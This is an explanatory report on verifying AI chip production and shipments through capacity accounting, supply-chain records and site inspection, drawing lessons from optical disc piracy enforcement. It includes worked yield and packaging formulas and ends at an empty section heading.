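# Verifying AI chip production and shipments through capacity accounting and site inspection

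## How AI chips are made and what a verifier would count

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI systems. It comes in a package with one or more dies, which are pieces of patterned silicon, and fast memory. The largest AI models need thousands of these chips at once, so governments that want to monitor or limit AI development have something physical to count. Verifying chip production means checking claims about how many chips a plant made, where they went and who holds them now.

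Most checks begin with a declaration, in which a plant or state lists its equipment, output and stocks. A verifier, such as a government agency or an international inspectorate, then estimates how much the plant could have made. It compares that estimate with the declared output and with legitimate demand, meaning the quantity that lawful, identified customers can be shown to want. This comparison is called capacity accounting. A plant with far more capacity than its lawful customers need may have idle machines or unreported output.

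Export controls on chips already exist, and their rules keep changing. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. Its officers can make an end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the user named in the licence. Recent rules also involve counting. The *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes a licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip under which an exporter must show that sales to China will not reduce the manufacturing capacity available to US customers. Epoch AI also reports a January 2026 rule that caps H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales. An export controller therefore needs to know how many controlled chips went to each buyer, whether they are still there and, for the H200, how many chips have been sold to US buyers.

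The other setting is international agreements on AI, which so far are only proposals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which states report to an international body the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of every machine used to make the chips. Inspectors would need to know the whole stock of chips, old and new, and every plant that could add to it.

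### From design to data centre

Production begins with a designer such as Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. None of these four makes its own dies. Each sends its design to a foundry, a company that runs fabs (plants that make dies) for other firms. Often another company works between the designer and the foundry. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names Broadcom as Google's long-running partner on its TPU chips, and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's partners on Trainium. At this step a verifier can count chip models and orders, and has to know which company's records list the orders.

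The fab makes dies on blank silicon discs, called wafers, by adding and patterning one layer after another. Each blank wafer that enters production is a wafer start, and the industry states plant capacity in wafer starts per month. Patterning the finest layers requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes most of the logic dies (the ones that do the arithmetic) on processes labelled 3 to 5 nanometres. A verifier could count the wafers entering the fab, the wafers leaving it and the EUV machines. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, puts TSMC's monthly target for its 3-nanometre process at 165,000 wafers.

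Before the wafer is cut, test equipment probes each die and records which ones work. The share that works is the yield, and from this point the useful unit to count is the working die. The log can understate the number of working dies if good ones are recorded as scrap. An inspector who did not watch the test has only the log to rely on, unless the plant has kept the rejected dies.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stacked form of the DRAM that computers use as ordinary working memory, feeds data to the logic die at high speed and is made in a separate set of factories. A verifier can count stacks or gigabytes, though the number per chip changes with each generation. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes against 141 on the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Stacks can also be stockpiled, so an account of new HBM production alone would miss any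 held in reserve. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls closed that market. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that about 38% of world HBM supply that quarter was not used by the four big American designers, which fits reports of Chinese stockpiling.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and the HBM into one unit. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring. CoWoS capacity is also given in wafers per month, which can cause confusion because a CoWoS wafer carries packages, while a logic wafer carries dies. Zeng gives a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month for TSMC. *Masters of the Supply Chain*, from the analyst firm Creative Strategies, gives 140,000 for the end of 2026 and notes that full-year output will be considerably lower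 than that rate implies, since capacity grows through the year. Some chips go instead to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company (OSAT), which packages and tests chips for other companies. After this step, a verifier can count finished packages, each of which is one AI chip.

Final testing removes defective packages. The rest can carry serial numbers, and a list of these lets an inspector ask to see a particular chip, which a total count does not allow. Assemblers then mount the packages on boards and build them into servers with host processors, networking and cooling. A server holds several AI chips, so the record has to link each chip's serial number to the server that contains it.

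At the data centre, the unit often changes again, to computing capacity, which can be expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Ownership of computing capacity is fairly concentrated too. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025.

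Counts from different production steps do not match on any given day, even when everyone reports honestly. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. The chips shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers made from roughly September 2024 to August 2025. Installation adds another delay. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation, assuming a one-quarter lag. A verifier who ignored these delays would wrongly count millions of chips as missing when they were unfinished or not yet installed.

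### A supply chain in few hands

Market trackers measure concentration in different ways. The foundry figures below come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) supplies the HBM shares, and The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) covers all DRAM for a later quarter. Nvidia's share, from Voronoi's *Ranked*, is its share of five designers' combined H100-equivalents. The ASML entry is based on the notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It.

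| Product | Leading suppliers | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity shipped | Nvidia 65.5% | Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV machines | ASML, sole maker | undated | If Anyone Builds It |
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC about 90% | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| All foundry work, by revenue | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
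| All DRAM, by revenue | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 29%, Micron 21%, CXMT 9% | Q3 2026 | The Korea Times |

TSMC's share depends heavily on how the market is defined. On IDC's broader "Foundry 2.0" measure, which includes companies that make chips they design themselves, Zeng expects it to reach only 44% in 2026. The 90% figure is the relevant one for AI chips, but it may not hold, because Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Nvidia's share is also uncertain. International Business Times' *10 Best AI Chip Makers in 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 80–85% of the accelerator market in early 2026 but gives no method. In China, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's was 28% in the first half of 2026, according to IDC figures in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report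 finds* (2026).

Because AI chip production is concentrated, a verifier has few places to watch. The draft treaty's notes suggest that only two or three plants support the five-nanometre process behind most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, base their case for monitoring production under an international agreement on the same fact. They propose tracking every new chip from the fab to its installation in a monitored facility, and they argue that if tracking failed, the parties could still halt production because so few plants exist.

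Separate companies also keep their own records of the same chips. SK Hynix records how many memory stacks it sold, TSMC how many packages it assembled, and Nvidia how many it ordered, so comparing these records could expose a false figure in one of them. This check is weaker for logic and packaging, because TSMC keeps the records for both.

Baker compares chip verification with nuclear inspection, the field with the longest experience of such work. The supply chain for high-end chips is much more concentrated than the one for uranium and its processing equipment. But uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and chip-making has no obvious equivalent.

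### Plants that also make phone chips

The most advanced fabs also make chips for smartphones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American AI designers took about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025. TrendForce reports that in the second quarter of 2026, AI processors kept TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines full, while chips stocked for new iPhones also added to its sales.

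A verifier therefore can't learn much about AI chip production from a total wafer count. If fabs moved one in every hundred leading-edge wafers from phone chips to AI chips, the total would stay the same, but the AI designers' supply would rise by about 9%, from eleven wafers in every hundred to twelve. To detect a shift of that size, a verifier has to know which design is on each wafer.

HBM and advanced packaging are better indicators of AI chip production, because makers produce both almost entirely for AI. Once TSMC had expanded CoWoS supply through 2025, the four designers took roughly 80–85% of it, and they took nearly all HBM in the second half of that year. But memory factories also serve mixed uses. S&P Global (2026) describes makers moving capacity from conventional DRAM to HBM to meet demand. Those plants can also switch back. Finished AI chips are easier to distinguish from other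 chips. *If Anyone Builds It* points to the large HBM capacity of current AI chips and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but acknowledges that designs will change.

### Four ways out of the accounts

Chips can escape a count because a plant or state never reported making them (undeclared production) or because they went missing afterwards. Baker's hypothetical agreement covers both, and his list reduces to four ways chips can escape, the first three of which are forms of undeclared production.

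The operator of a declared fab could list its machines truthfully but under-report what they made. It could leave wafers out of its records, or claim a lower yield than it achieved and keep the extra chips. The surplus would still have to leave the building, so Baker's measures include portal monitoring, which means continuously checking everything that enters or leaves a site through its gates.

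**Undeclared machines at a declared fab.** The operator leaves some machines off the declared equipment list and might keep them in a room missing from the site plans. Any capacity estimate based on that list is then too low. The declared output can still look entirely plausible, because it matches what the declared machines would make.

A **hidden fab** has no declaration to test, so the evidence has to come from construction, purchases of materials and machines, or informants. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because the plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect that to change if the computing power needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, since simpler and smaller plants might then be enough. Production in China that foreign monitors cannot reach poses a related problem, although many of those plants are not secret.

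**Diversion after production** means moving declared goods to an undeclared or forbidden user or place. The factory's figures are correct, but the chips later disappear from a warehouse, a truck or a data centre. An operator can also divert chips at the end of their working lives by reporting that it melted them down when it actually passed them on. Export controllers already face this problem. The Standard notes that smugglers have brought Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips into China, where US rules bar their sale.

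## Optical disc plants: capacity set against legitimate demand

In the early 2000s, music, film and software companies tried using capacity accounting against CD and DVD piracy. A production line in a disc factory moulds optical-grade polycarbonate, a clear plastic, against a stamper that carries the recording. The same line can press a licensed album and then, with a different stamper, a pirated one. Honest and dishonest plants therefore had the same machinery, so rights holders compared quantities instead, as is also done under rules on tobacco and narcotics supply.

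### Counting production lines

The broadest estimate came from the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of seven trade associations representing more than 1,900 US companies. Every year IIPA asks the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to put countries with weak copyright protection on its watch lists. IIPA's *Estimated Optical Disc Production Capacity in 80 Countries/Territories* (2007) counts 1,077 plants and 8,928 production lines in 2006. Dividing capacity by lines gives 3.5 million discs a year for nearly every entry, so the method is essentially to multiply the number of lines by that figure. China's 1,482 lines give 5,187 million discs a year. Taiwan had the most lines, 2,795, and a capacity of about 9,783 million. IIPA reports a total of about 31.8 billion for all 80 places, although its subtotal for Asia is 294 million higher than the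 sum of the entries. In its covering letter to USTR, IIPA (2007) refers readers to Appendix B of the submission for the methodology.

The choice of multiplier matters far more than the addition error. At 3.5 million discs a year, a line running nonstop would finish one disc every nine seconds, and other evidence suggests that lines are faster. For Poland, Ukraine and Kazakhstan, IIPA replaced its standard method with plant visits or different per-line estimates, which work out to 5.3 to 5.8 million discs per line. *Commercial Piracy Report* (2004), from IFPI, the recording industry's international federation, puts the capacity of 68 lines shut down in 2003 at more than 300 million discs, or at least 4.4 million each. If every line in IIPA's survey matched the Polish average of 5.4 million, world capacity would be about 48 billion discs.

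Output per line can also rise without new machines. CDRinfo's *Optodisc Technology to expand monthly capacity to 50 million DVD discs* (2005) describes a Taiwanese manufacturer's plan to expand by buying equipment, cutting defects and shortening the time each disc took on its existing lines. Someone counting Optodisc's lines would have missed the gains from fewer defects and faster production. Chip plants pose the same problem when their yield improves.

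### Adding a figure for demand

IIPA's table doesn't include demand, but IFPI published demand figures for ten territories, using estimates from the firm Understanding & Solutions. Malaysia had the widest gap relative to its size: in 2003 its plants could make 1,860 million discs a year, and legitimate domestic demand was 60 million. IFPI stated that capacity in the ten territories was at least nine times local demand. That is true of the ten combined, but Poland's capacity was only about three times its demand and China's was between four and five times.

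IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2005 Commercial Piracy Report* (2005) repeats the comparison for eleven territories in 2004. It also sorts countries by the share of music sales that was pirated. The table below combines the two sets of figures and adds the ratio.

| Territory | Capacity (million discs) | Legitimate demand (million discs) | Capacity as a multiple of demand | Pirate share of local music sales |
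|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2,500 | 60 | 42 | over 50% |
| Taiwan | 10,700 | 300 | 36 | 25–50% |
| Hong Kong | 2,700 | 90 | 30 | 10–24% |
| Mexico | 1,600 | 110 | 15 | over 50% |
| Pakistan | 400 | 30 | 13 | over 50% |
| Thailand | 600 | 50 | 12 | 25–50% |
| Singapore | 700 | 60 | 12 | under 10% |
| Russia | 450 | 60 | 8 | over 50% |
| China | 5,800 | 1,100 | 5 | over 50% |
| Brazil | 600 | 120 | 5 | over 50% |
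| Poland | 600 | 150 | 4 | 25–50% |

The multiple is a poor guide to the piracy shown in the last column. Hong Kong's multiple was six times China's, yet Hong Kong had far less piracy at home, and IFPI calls China by far the world's largest pirate market. The comparison is imperfect because the last column covers local purchases but not exports from local plants. Even so, an inspector who ranked these places by surplus alone would have put China near the bottom.

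The capacity figures are also uncertain. IIPA put Malaysia's capacity at 570.5 million discs for 2006, less than a quarter of IFPI's figure for 2004. Both estimates are at least nine times legitimate domestic demand, but the surpluses they imply differ by almost two billion discs.

### How much of the surplus was piracy?

IFPI's figures make it hard to believe IIPA's claim that much of the difference between capacity and legitimate demand benefited pirates. IFPI estimated that plants pressed 575 million pirate music discs worldwide in 2004, while the surplus in the eleven territories was 24.52 billion discs, about 43 times as many. The 575 million excludes pirated films, games and software pressed on the same lines, but these would have had to total roughly 24 billion discs in a year to account for the rest.

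Exports explain part of the gap, especially in Taiwan. The demand column counts only domestic demand, but Taiwan was the world's largest supplier of blank recordable discs. CDRinfo, a storage-industry news site, reports estimates from the trade association JRIA that put 2005 demand for recordable DVDs at 1,467 million in North America, 1,342 million in Europe and 507 million in Japan. The total is eleven times Taiwan's domestic demand for discs of every kind. Taiwanese plants did not supply all of these DVDs, but the share they did supply should count towards their legitimate demand.

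Idle machines explain some of the rest. Cheng and Sauve report in *Optical storage discs* that Taiwan's disc makers went from very little business in the first half of one year to full use of their capacity in the third quarter. A capacity estimate would not have shown this swing in output.

Taiwan did have a piracy problem. CDRinfo's *U.S. takes on Taiwan for poor copyright protection* (2002) quotes a senior US trade official who considered it one of the largest producers of pirated discs in the world. But later developments make it hard to infer the level of piracy from surplus capacity. Taiwan's estimated capacity rose from 7,900 million discs in 2003 to 10,700 million in 2004, and over roughly the same period IFPI credited a government campaign with significantly reducing physical piracy there.

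IIPA warned that large numbers of plants and production lines do not directly correlate with piracy, because factories in Taiwan, Hong Kong, the United States and much of Europe fill legal orders. For 2007, it listed China, Russia, Thailand, Indonesia and Nigeria as trouble spots. Nigeria had only about 0.6% of the capacity in the survey, so IIPA must have relied on other evidence to include it.

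Legal orders could still supply piracy, because pirates bought blank discs from ordinary factories and recorded on them. In March 2006, customs officers in Uruguay seized two million blank CDs, made in Malaysia and Taiwan, that were bound for illegal use in Brazil. The factories could have reported every one of those discs truthfully, so a better capacity estimate would not have revealed that they were diverted after production.

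A surplus was therefore a reasonable basis for choosing which plants to inspect, but it did not prove that a given plant was pirating. It was more informative when measured for a narrow type of product. IIPA's *2002 Special 301 Report* (2002) notes that Malaysia had licensed five DVD lines although there were almost no legitimate DVD orders, and that applications for about ten more were pending. An owner with so few lawful orders would struggle to explain even one busy line, and an inspector could ask who the customer was and check the answer. For AI chips, this favours comparisons for a particular chip or package over comparisons of total wafer output.

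Nearly all of these numbers come from rights holders, who wanted governments to act and had an interest in showing a large problem. Independent checks were scarce. Yager (2010), a director at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, wrote in *Observations on Efforts to Quantify the Economic Effects* that data on illicit trade are inherently difficult to obtain. GAO's *Intellectual Property* concludes that nobody could substantiate three widely cited US government estimates of losses from counterfeiting. These findings concern economic losses and do not test the disc counts. In the disc figures, the industry's interest is clearest in IFPI's choice to compare the entire capacity of exporting economies with only their domestic demand. IIPA's multiplier, by contrast, looks low.

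### Licences, codes and records

Governments needed a right to enter a particular plant, and records to examine, to find out what it was making. APEC's *Effective Practices for Regulations Related to Optical Disc Production* (2003) collects the rules that governments in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum had adopted or were drafting. The United States submitted the paper, which argues that regulating plants is simpler and more efficient than suing or prosecuting pirates under copyright law.

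A central authority first licenses each plant for a limited term. Hong Kong and Malaysia used renewable three-year licences. The holder may make discs only at the licensed address, must accept surprise inspections, and must verify that customers hold the rights to what they order. Makers of stampers and masters also need licences.

Each disc also has to carry a source identification (SID) code, which IFPI developed with the electronics company Philips. The plant's moulds imprint the code, so investigators who find a pirate copy can trace it to a factory. APEC recommends a ban on making or possessing moulds without the proper code, and on trying to alter or scrape off a code. The code identifies the plant and its equipment but not the individual disc, whereas a serial number on an AI chip would identify the individual chip.

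Plants must then keep records of machinery transfers, raw materials, discs produced, and orders received and filled, along with a sample of every title. Malaysia also required monthly production reports. Inspectors can check these records against each other. Suppose a plant bought enough polycarbonate for ten million discs but reported making six million. The manager would have to show the unused plastic or evidence of unusually high waste. The check fails if the plant also buys plastic without recording it, which is why APEC wants governments to license imports and exports of raw materials.

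The same rule covers manufacturing equipment. APEC describes these import and export licences as automatic, meaning that the authority does not refuse them, which keeps them within world trade rules. The licences give the government a running count of machines to compare with what each plant declares, but they can't cap a country's capacity. China applied its import rules more forcefully in the late 1990s. According to APEC, it shut factories that had imported equipment without authorisation and blocked further equipment imports.

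Inspectors should be able to arrive without notice at any hour, take sample discs, seize equipment and force their way in if the owner refuses entry. APEC explains that rogue managers used delays at the door to get rid of evidence. Search powers extend to unlicensed premises because a pirate could otherwise avoid inspection by never applying for a licence. Serious offences can lead to prison sentences for company officers and closure of the plant.

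### Results in Hong Kong, Malaysia and Taiwan

APEC credits Hong Kong's licensing and strict enforcement with curtailing pirate production, but gives no count of inspections. The other evidence is indirect. The monthly scale on Hong Kong Customs' *Statistics on Infringing Optical Disc Cases* runs to 2.5 million seized discs for 2003 and 2004, but only to 0.6 million on the chart for the following two years. Peak seizures had fallen, which could mean less piracy, smaller stocks or a change in pirates' methods. Hong Kong also pursued its largest offenders for years. After a seizure of 19 million discs in 1998, a six-year international investigation ended with jail sentences of six and a half years for two former directors of a disc manufacturer.

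Malaysia's Optical Disc Act came into force in September 2000. According to IIPA, by early 2002 the government had licensed 43 plants with 109 lines and carried out about 30 inspections. Inspectors found some breaches and gave the plants two weeks to correct them. IIPA complained that the inspectors lacked technical training and had no instructions for collecting sample discs, so some brought back damaged ones that a laboratory could not use. It also reported that they withheld most of the samples from industry investigators, although the ministry had no laboratory of its own, and that at least two plants received licences even though earlier raids had caught them making pirate discs.

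The ministry later announced that it would station officers inside the plants. It also appears to have stopped issuing new licences after the summer of 2001. IIPA wanted this policy made permanent because capacity already far exceeded legitimate orders. Using the surplus to justify limiting growth requires less certainty than using it to accuse a plant of piracy. According to APEC, Malaysia had closed nine illegal plants and removed 21 production lines by July 2003. IFPI still put the country's domestic piracy rate above 50% in 2004.

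Taiwan published the fullest inspection figures. Its Joint Optical Disk Enforcement Taskforce (JODE) made 916 inspections in 2008, 508 of them at night, and found no major violations. In 2009 it made 820 inspections and found two major violations and 2,000 illegal discs. If Taiwan still had about 83 plants, the number IIPA counted in 2006, each would have received roughly ten visits a year on average.

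Inspectors found only two violations in 1,736 inspections in Taiwan, which had the world's largest disc capacity. The inspections may have deterred pirates, or inspectors may have missed violations. Pirates may also have left the factories and begun recording on blank discs instead. IIPA reports that these burned discs made up the overwhelming majority of Taiwan's pirate seizures in 2006, and that the syndicates behind commercial burning were often the same ones that had run the factories. The inspection figures don't show which explanation is right, but they don't support the idea that Taiwan's plants were using their surplus capacity for piracy on a large scale.

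In China, even licensed factories supplied the trade in pirated discs in 2007, alongside unlicensed factories and smugglers, according to USTR. IIPA complained in its *2007 Special 301 Report* (2007) that China had closed some plants temporarily in March 2006 but taken no further action, which left the owners free to reopen or move.

Indonesia shows how inspections could produce better evidence than the accounts did. A leaked cable from US Embassy Jakarta (2007) describes how officials let IFPI's laboratory in England analyse disc samples from plant visits. The laboratory linked at least six factories to piracy. They had 27 lines, about a fifth of the 145 that IIPA had counted in the country, and the owner of one chaired the association of legally registered disc factories. A national surplus could not have identified these plants or shown their share of the country's lines.

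### Erased codes and burned discs

Pirates responded to the codes by removing or forging them. CDRinfo's *Officials Seize 1.64 Million Illegal DVDs In China* (2007) describes a raid in Guangzhou in which officials found 1.79 million discs and 30 machines for erasing SID codes. Besides reading the printed code, IFPI's laboratory examined discs under a microscope and measured them to identify the plant that had pressed them. In at least one case, this exposed a false mould code. The method requires genuine samples from each plant for comparison, which is why the poor sampling in Malaysia mattered.

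Some factory production moved to places with weaker rules. IIPA names Bangladesh, Nigeria and Vietnam among the destinations. Between 2005 and 2006, its survey figures rose from two plants to six in Bangladesh and from 36 lines to 52 in Nigeria, but did not change in Vietnam.

The larger way around plant controls was to leave factories altogether and copy discs on CD burners. A burner fitted in an ordinary room and by 2003 could copy a full album in about three minutes. When police in Malaysia raided a burning operation in March 2001, they found 440 burners that could make an estimated 1.2 million discs a month, as much as four pressing lines at IIPA's standard rate. In a leaflet on organised crime, IFPI attributes the move away from pressing to enforcement pressure and describes three hidden workshops in the Ukrainian city of Odessa that copied discs around the clock in 2002. By 2004, IFPI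 estimated that there were 560 million burned pirate music discs worldwide, nearly as many as the 575 million pressed ones.

Counts of production lines did not include these burners, and plant inspectors had no reason to visit the apartments and offices where pirates kept them. IIPA acknowledged in 2007 that more effective factory regulation had made burning nearly its biggest threat in physical goods. Its methodology appendix that year still covered disc factories and their capacity, but the appendix title in IIPA's *2011 Special 301* (2011) lists only unlicensed software, piracy losses and piracy levels.

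Pirates could replace a pressing line with roughly a hundred cheap CD burners, but frontier AI chips still need fabs, which Koopmanschap and Barten judge impossible to hide. As long as that remains true, inspecting plants is likely to work better for chips than it did for discs.

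## Estimating how many AI chips a plant can make

IIPA could estimate disc capacity with a single multiplication. Estimating AI chip capacity takes more steps, because logic dies, memory and packaging can each run short and because many dies don't work. A verifier calculates how many chips each of the three inputs would allow, and the smallest result is the maximum number of chips that can be finished.

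### From wafers to working dies

The logic estimate begins with wafer starts. Rectangular dies don't fit neatly on a round wafer, so the number of complete dies (candidates) is smaller than the wafer's area divided by the die's area. A common approximation is:

candidate dies per wafer = πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies along the edge. For a die of 814 mm², the size of the H100's, on a standard 300 mm wafer, the terms are 86.8 and 23.4, which leaves about 63 candidate dies. Epoch AI also excludes a 3 mm rim that fabs can't use, which would lower the count to 60, but 63 is used here.

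The simplest yield model gives the share of working dies as e^(−area × defect density). It assumes that defects land at random and that a single defect ruins a die. For a die of 8.14 cm² and an illustrative density of 0.1 defects per cm², the exponent is −0.814 and about 44% of the dies work. A thousand wafers with 63,000 candidate dies would then yield about 27,900 good ones.

The estimate is very sensitive to defect density. At 0.05 defects per cm², the same wafers would yield 41,900 good dies, but at 0.2 they would yield only 12,400. Epoch AI has to estimate yields from public specifications and analyst reports because neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose them.

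Output also depends on die size. If a designer split each 814 mm² die into two 407 mm² dies, about 140 would fit on a wafer and 67% of them would work. The fab would get 67% more working silicon from the same wafers and machines.

The simple model also undercounts saleable dies. AI processors consist largely of repeated computing units, so a designer can switch off a damaged unit and sell the die in a product that needs fewer of them. Suppose these units cover 75% of the die and the designer accepts at most one defect, provided it falls in these units. The saleable share becomes e^(−AD) × (1 + 0.75AD), where A is the die area and D the defect density. In the example, this is 71%, or about 45,000 dies from the same thousand wafers.

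The second figure is probably more realistic. Epoch AI puts typical yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with larger dies towards the bottom of the range. A plant's declaration would have to state whether it counts only perfect dies or all usable ones, since the two counts here differ by 17,000 even if the plant reports accurately.

### From dies to finished chips

Suppose each chip needs two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The 27,900 good dies are enough for 13,950 chips, which need 111,600 stacks. If the designer also uses the partly defective dies, there are enough logic dies for about 22,500 chips, which need 180,000 stacks.

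Packaging capacity depends on how many interposers fit on a CoWoS wafer. Epoch AI estimates this from the layout of each chip's dies and memory, allowing 11 × 11 mm for an HBM stack. Two 814 mm² dies and eight stacks cover 2,596 mm². The dies-per-wafer formula gives about 14 packages of that size per 300 mm wafer. The true number would be a little lower, because the parts need gaps between them. In this example, a thousand logic wafers therefore need about a thousand CoWoS wafers.

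Some packages fail, and each failure also destroys the dies and memory inside. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of packages survive on CoWoS-S, the mature version of the process, and somewhat fewer on CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips. The full rule is:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per chip), (CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

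The next table applies this rule to an invented month's supply.

| Input | Supply in the month | Chips it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 27,900 good dies | 13,950 |
| Packaging | 800 CoWoS wafers | 11,200 |
| HBM | 100,000 stacks | 12,500 |

Packaging limits the month's output to 10,640 chips at a packaging yield of 95%. Counting the partly defective dies would not change that output, but it would raise the number of unused dies from 5,500 to about 22,600. The operator could store these and package them when capacity allows. A verifier who treats each month separately would miss this, so the account has to include unused dies and memory from earlier months.

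### What an outsider can observe

Inspectors under an international agreement could ask a fab for its wafer starts and test logs, but an export controller or independent analyst usually has to infer them.

A plant's EUV machines put a rough ceiling on its leading-edge wafer output. The ceiling equals the number of machines times exposures per hour times working hours, divided by the number of layers on each wafer that need EUV. In a hypothetical plant, ten machines making 150 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month could process 45,000 wafers a month if each wafer needed 20 EUV layers, or 36,000 if it needed 25. An outsider who knew only the number of machines would still have to estimate their speed, their downtime and the number of EUV layers in each design.

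Deliveries of EUV machines are easier to follow than their throughput. ASML is the only supplier, and each machine costs more than $150 million, according to equipment vendors who spoke to a newspaper cited by TrendForce (2026). The investor newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, by capitalregimeintelligence, reports that ASML plans to raise its capacity to build standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027. But these machines also pattern phone chips and advanced memory, and CoWoS packaging doesn't need them, so EUV deliveries can't reveal a packaging expansion.

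Company accounts give more precise numbers. TSMC publishes its wafer revenue by process, and Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, TSMC's 3-nanometre revenue was $8.01 billion. At $20,000 a wafer, that implies about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives 364,000 to 471,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and its figures for the whole year are about 7% below Epoch AI's.

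Taking a finished chip apart shows its die area, number of memory stacks and interposer size, which the formulas need for each chip. It doesn't show how many chips the plant made. A fab's electricity use could show that the plant had become busier, but not whether the extra wafers carried phone chips or AI chips.

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts and the trade press. Most of their figures cover the whole company rather than a particular plant. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), a blog post, describes TSMC running several fabs with identical recipes and tools. This could help a verifier apply a yield measured at one fab to another. It could also help TSMC move production between fabs, which would make a plant's share of the company total less predictable.

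### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer sold, adds chips that were built but not sold, and calculates the wafers, packaging and memory needed to make them. It then compares those quantities with the estimated world supply.

For Nvidia, Epoch AI splits the company's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using comments from earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. It assumes $33,000–42,000 for a B200 and $38,000–49,000 for a B300. For Google's TPUs, it starts with Broadcom's revenue, and for Amazon's Trainium2, with a volume that Amazon disclosed.

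Nvidia reported shipping 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, and Epoch AI's model estimated 2.54 million, about 15% fewer. For the earlier Hopper generation, Nvidia reported 4 million and the model estimated 4.3 million. The Hopper comparison is a weaker test than it looks because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing Nvidia's figure. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a coding error pushed the H100 and H200 estimate above Nvidia's disclosure, and Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly to bring the estimate back down.

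Sales figures leave out chips in storage, so Epoch AI also uses inventory accounts. When the United States restricted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided that sum by its estimated production cost per chip and got 600,000–700,000 chips, which matched independent reports. This result is useful to export controllers because the chips existed but had never appeared in sales.

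Epoch AI next converts chips into components by reversing the formulas in the worked example. It divides the number of chips by the expected output of each wafer to find how many wafers were needed. It also allows for production time, and now assumes that the logic wafer was finished 10 weeks before the sale instead of 16. This kind of change shifts wafers between quarters but affects the annual total much less.

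Subtracting the four big American designers' use from world supply leaves a remainder that, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, can include use by designers Epoch AI doesn't track, idle machines, stock held by suppliers and errors in the model. Epoch AI suggests using the same conversion to test the H200 licensing condition on capacity for US customers.

To show its uncertainty, Epoch AI runs the calculation 10,000 times with different values for yields, prices and other inputs, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of results. An earlier version of the calculation drew each value independently, which would make the range too narrow if errors in the inputs are correlated. For instance, an analyst who overestimates the price of the B200 would probably overestimate the B300's too, since both estimates draw on the same kinds of reports.

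Epoch AI's estimates mostly agree with other analysts', but more closely for some companies than others. JP Morgan estimated Nvidia's 2024 use of CoWoS at 192,000 wafers, close to Epoch AI's 187,000. JP Morgan's estimate for Broadcom was 70,000, which is 37% above Epoch AI's 51,000 for Google's TPUs, perhaps because Broadcom also packages chips for other customers. Some of the checks share a source with the inputs, since the website SemiWiki supplied both figures for total CoWoS capacity and the AMD and Google shares that Epoch AI uses for comparison.

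### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

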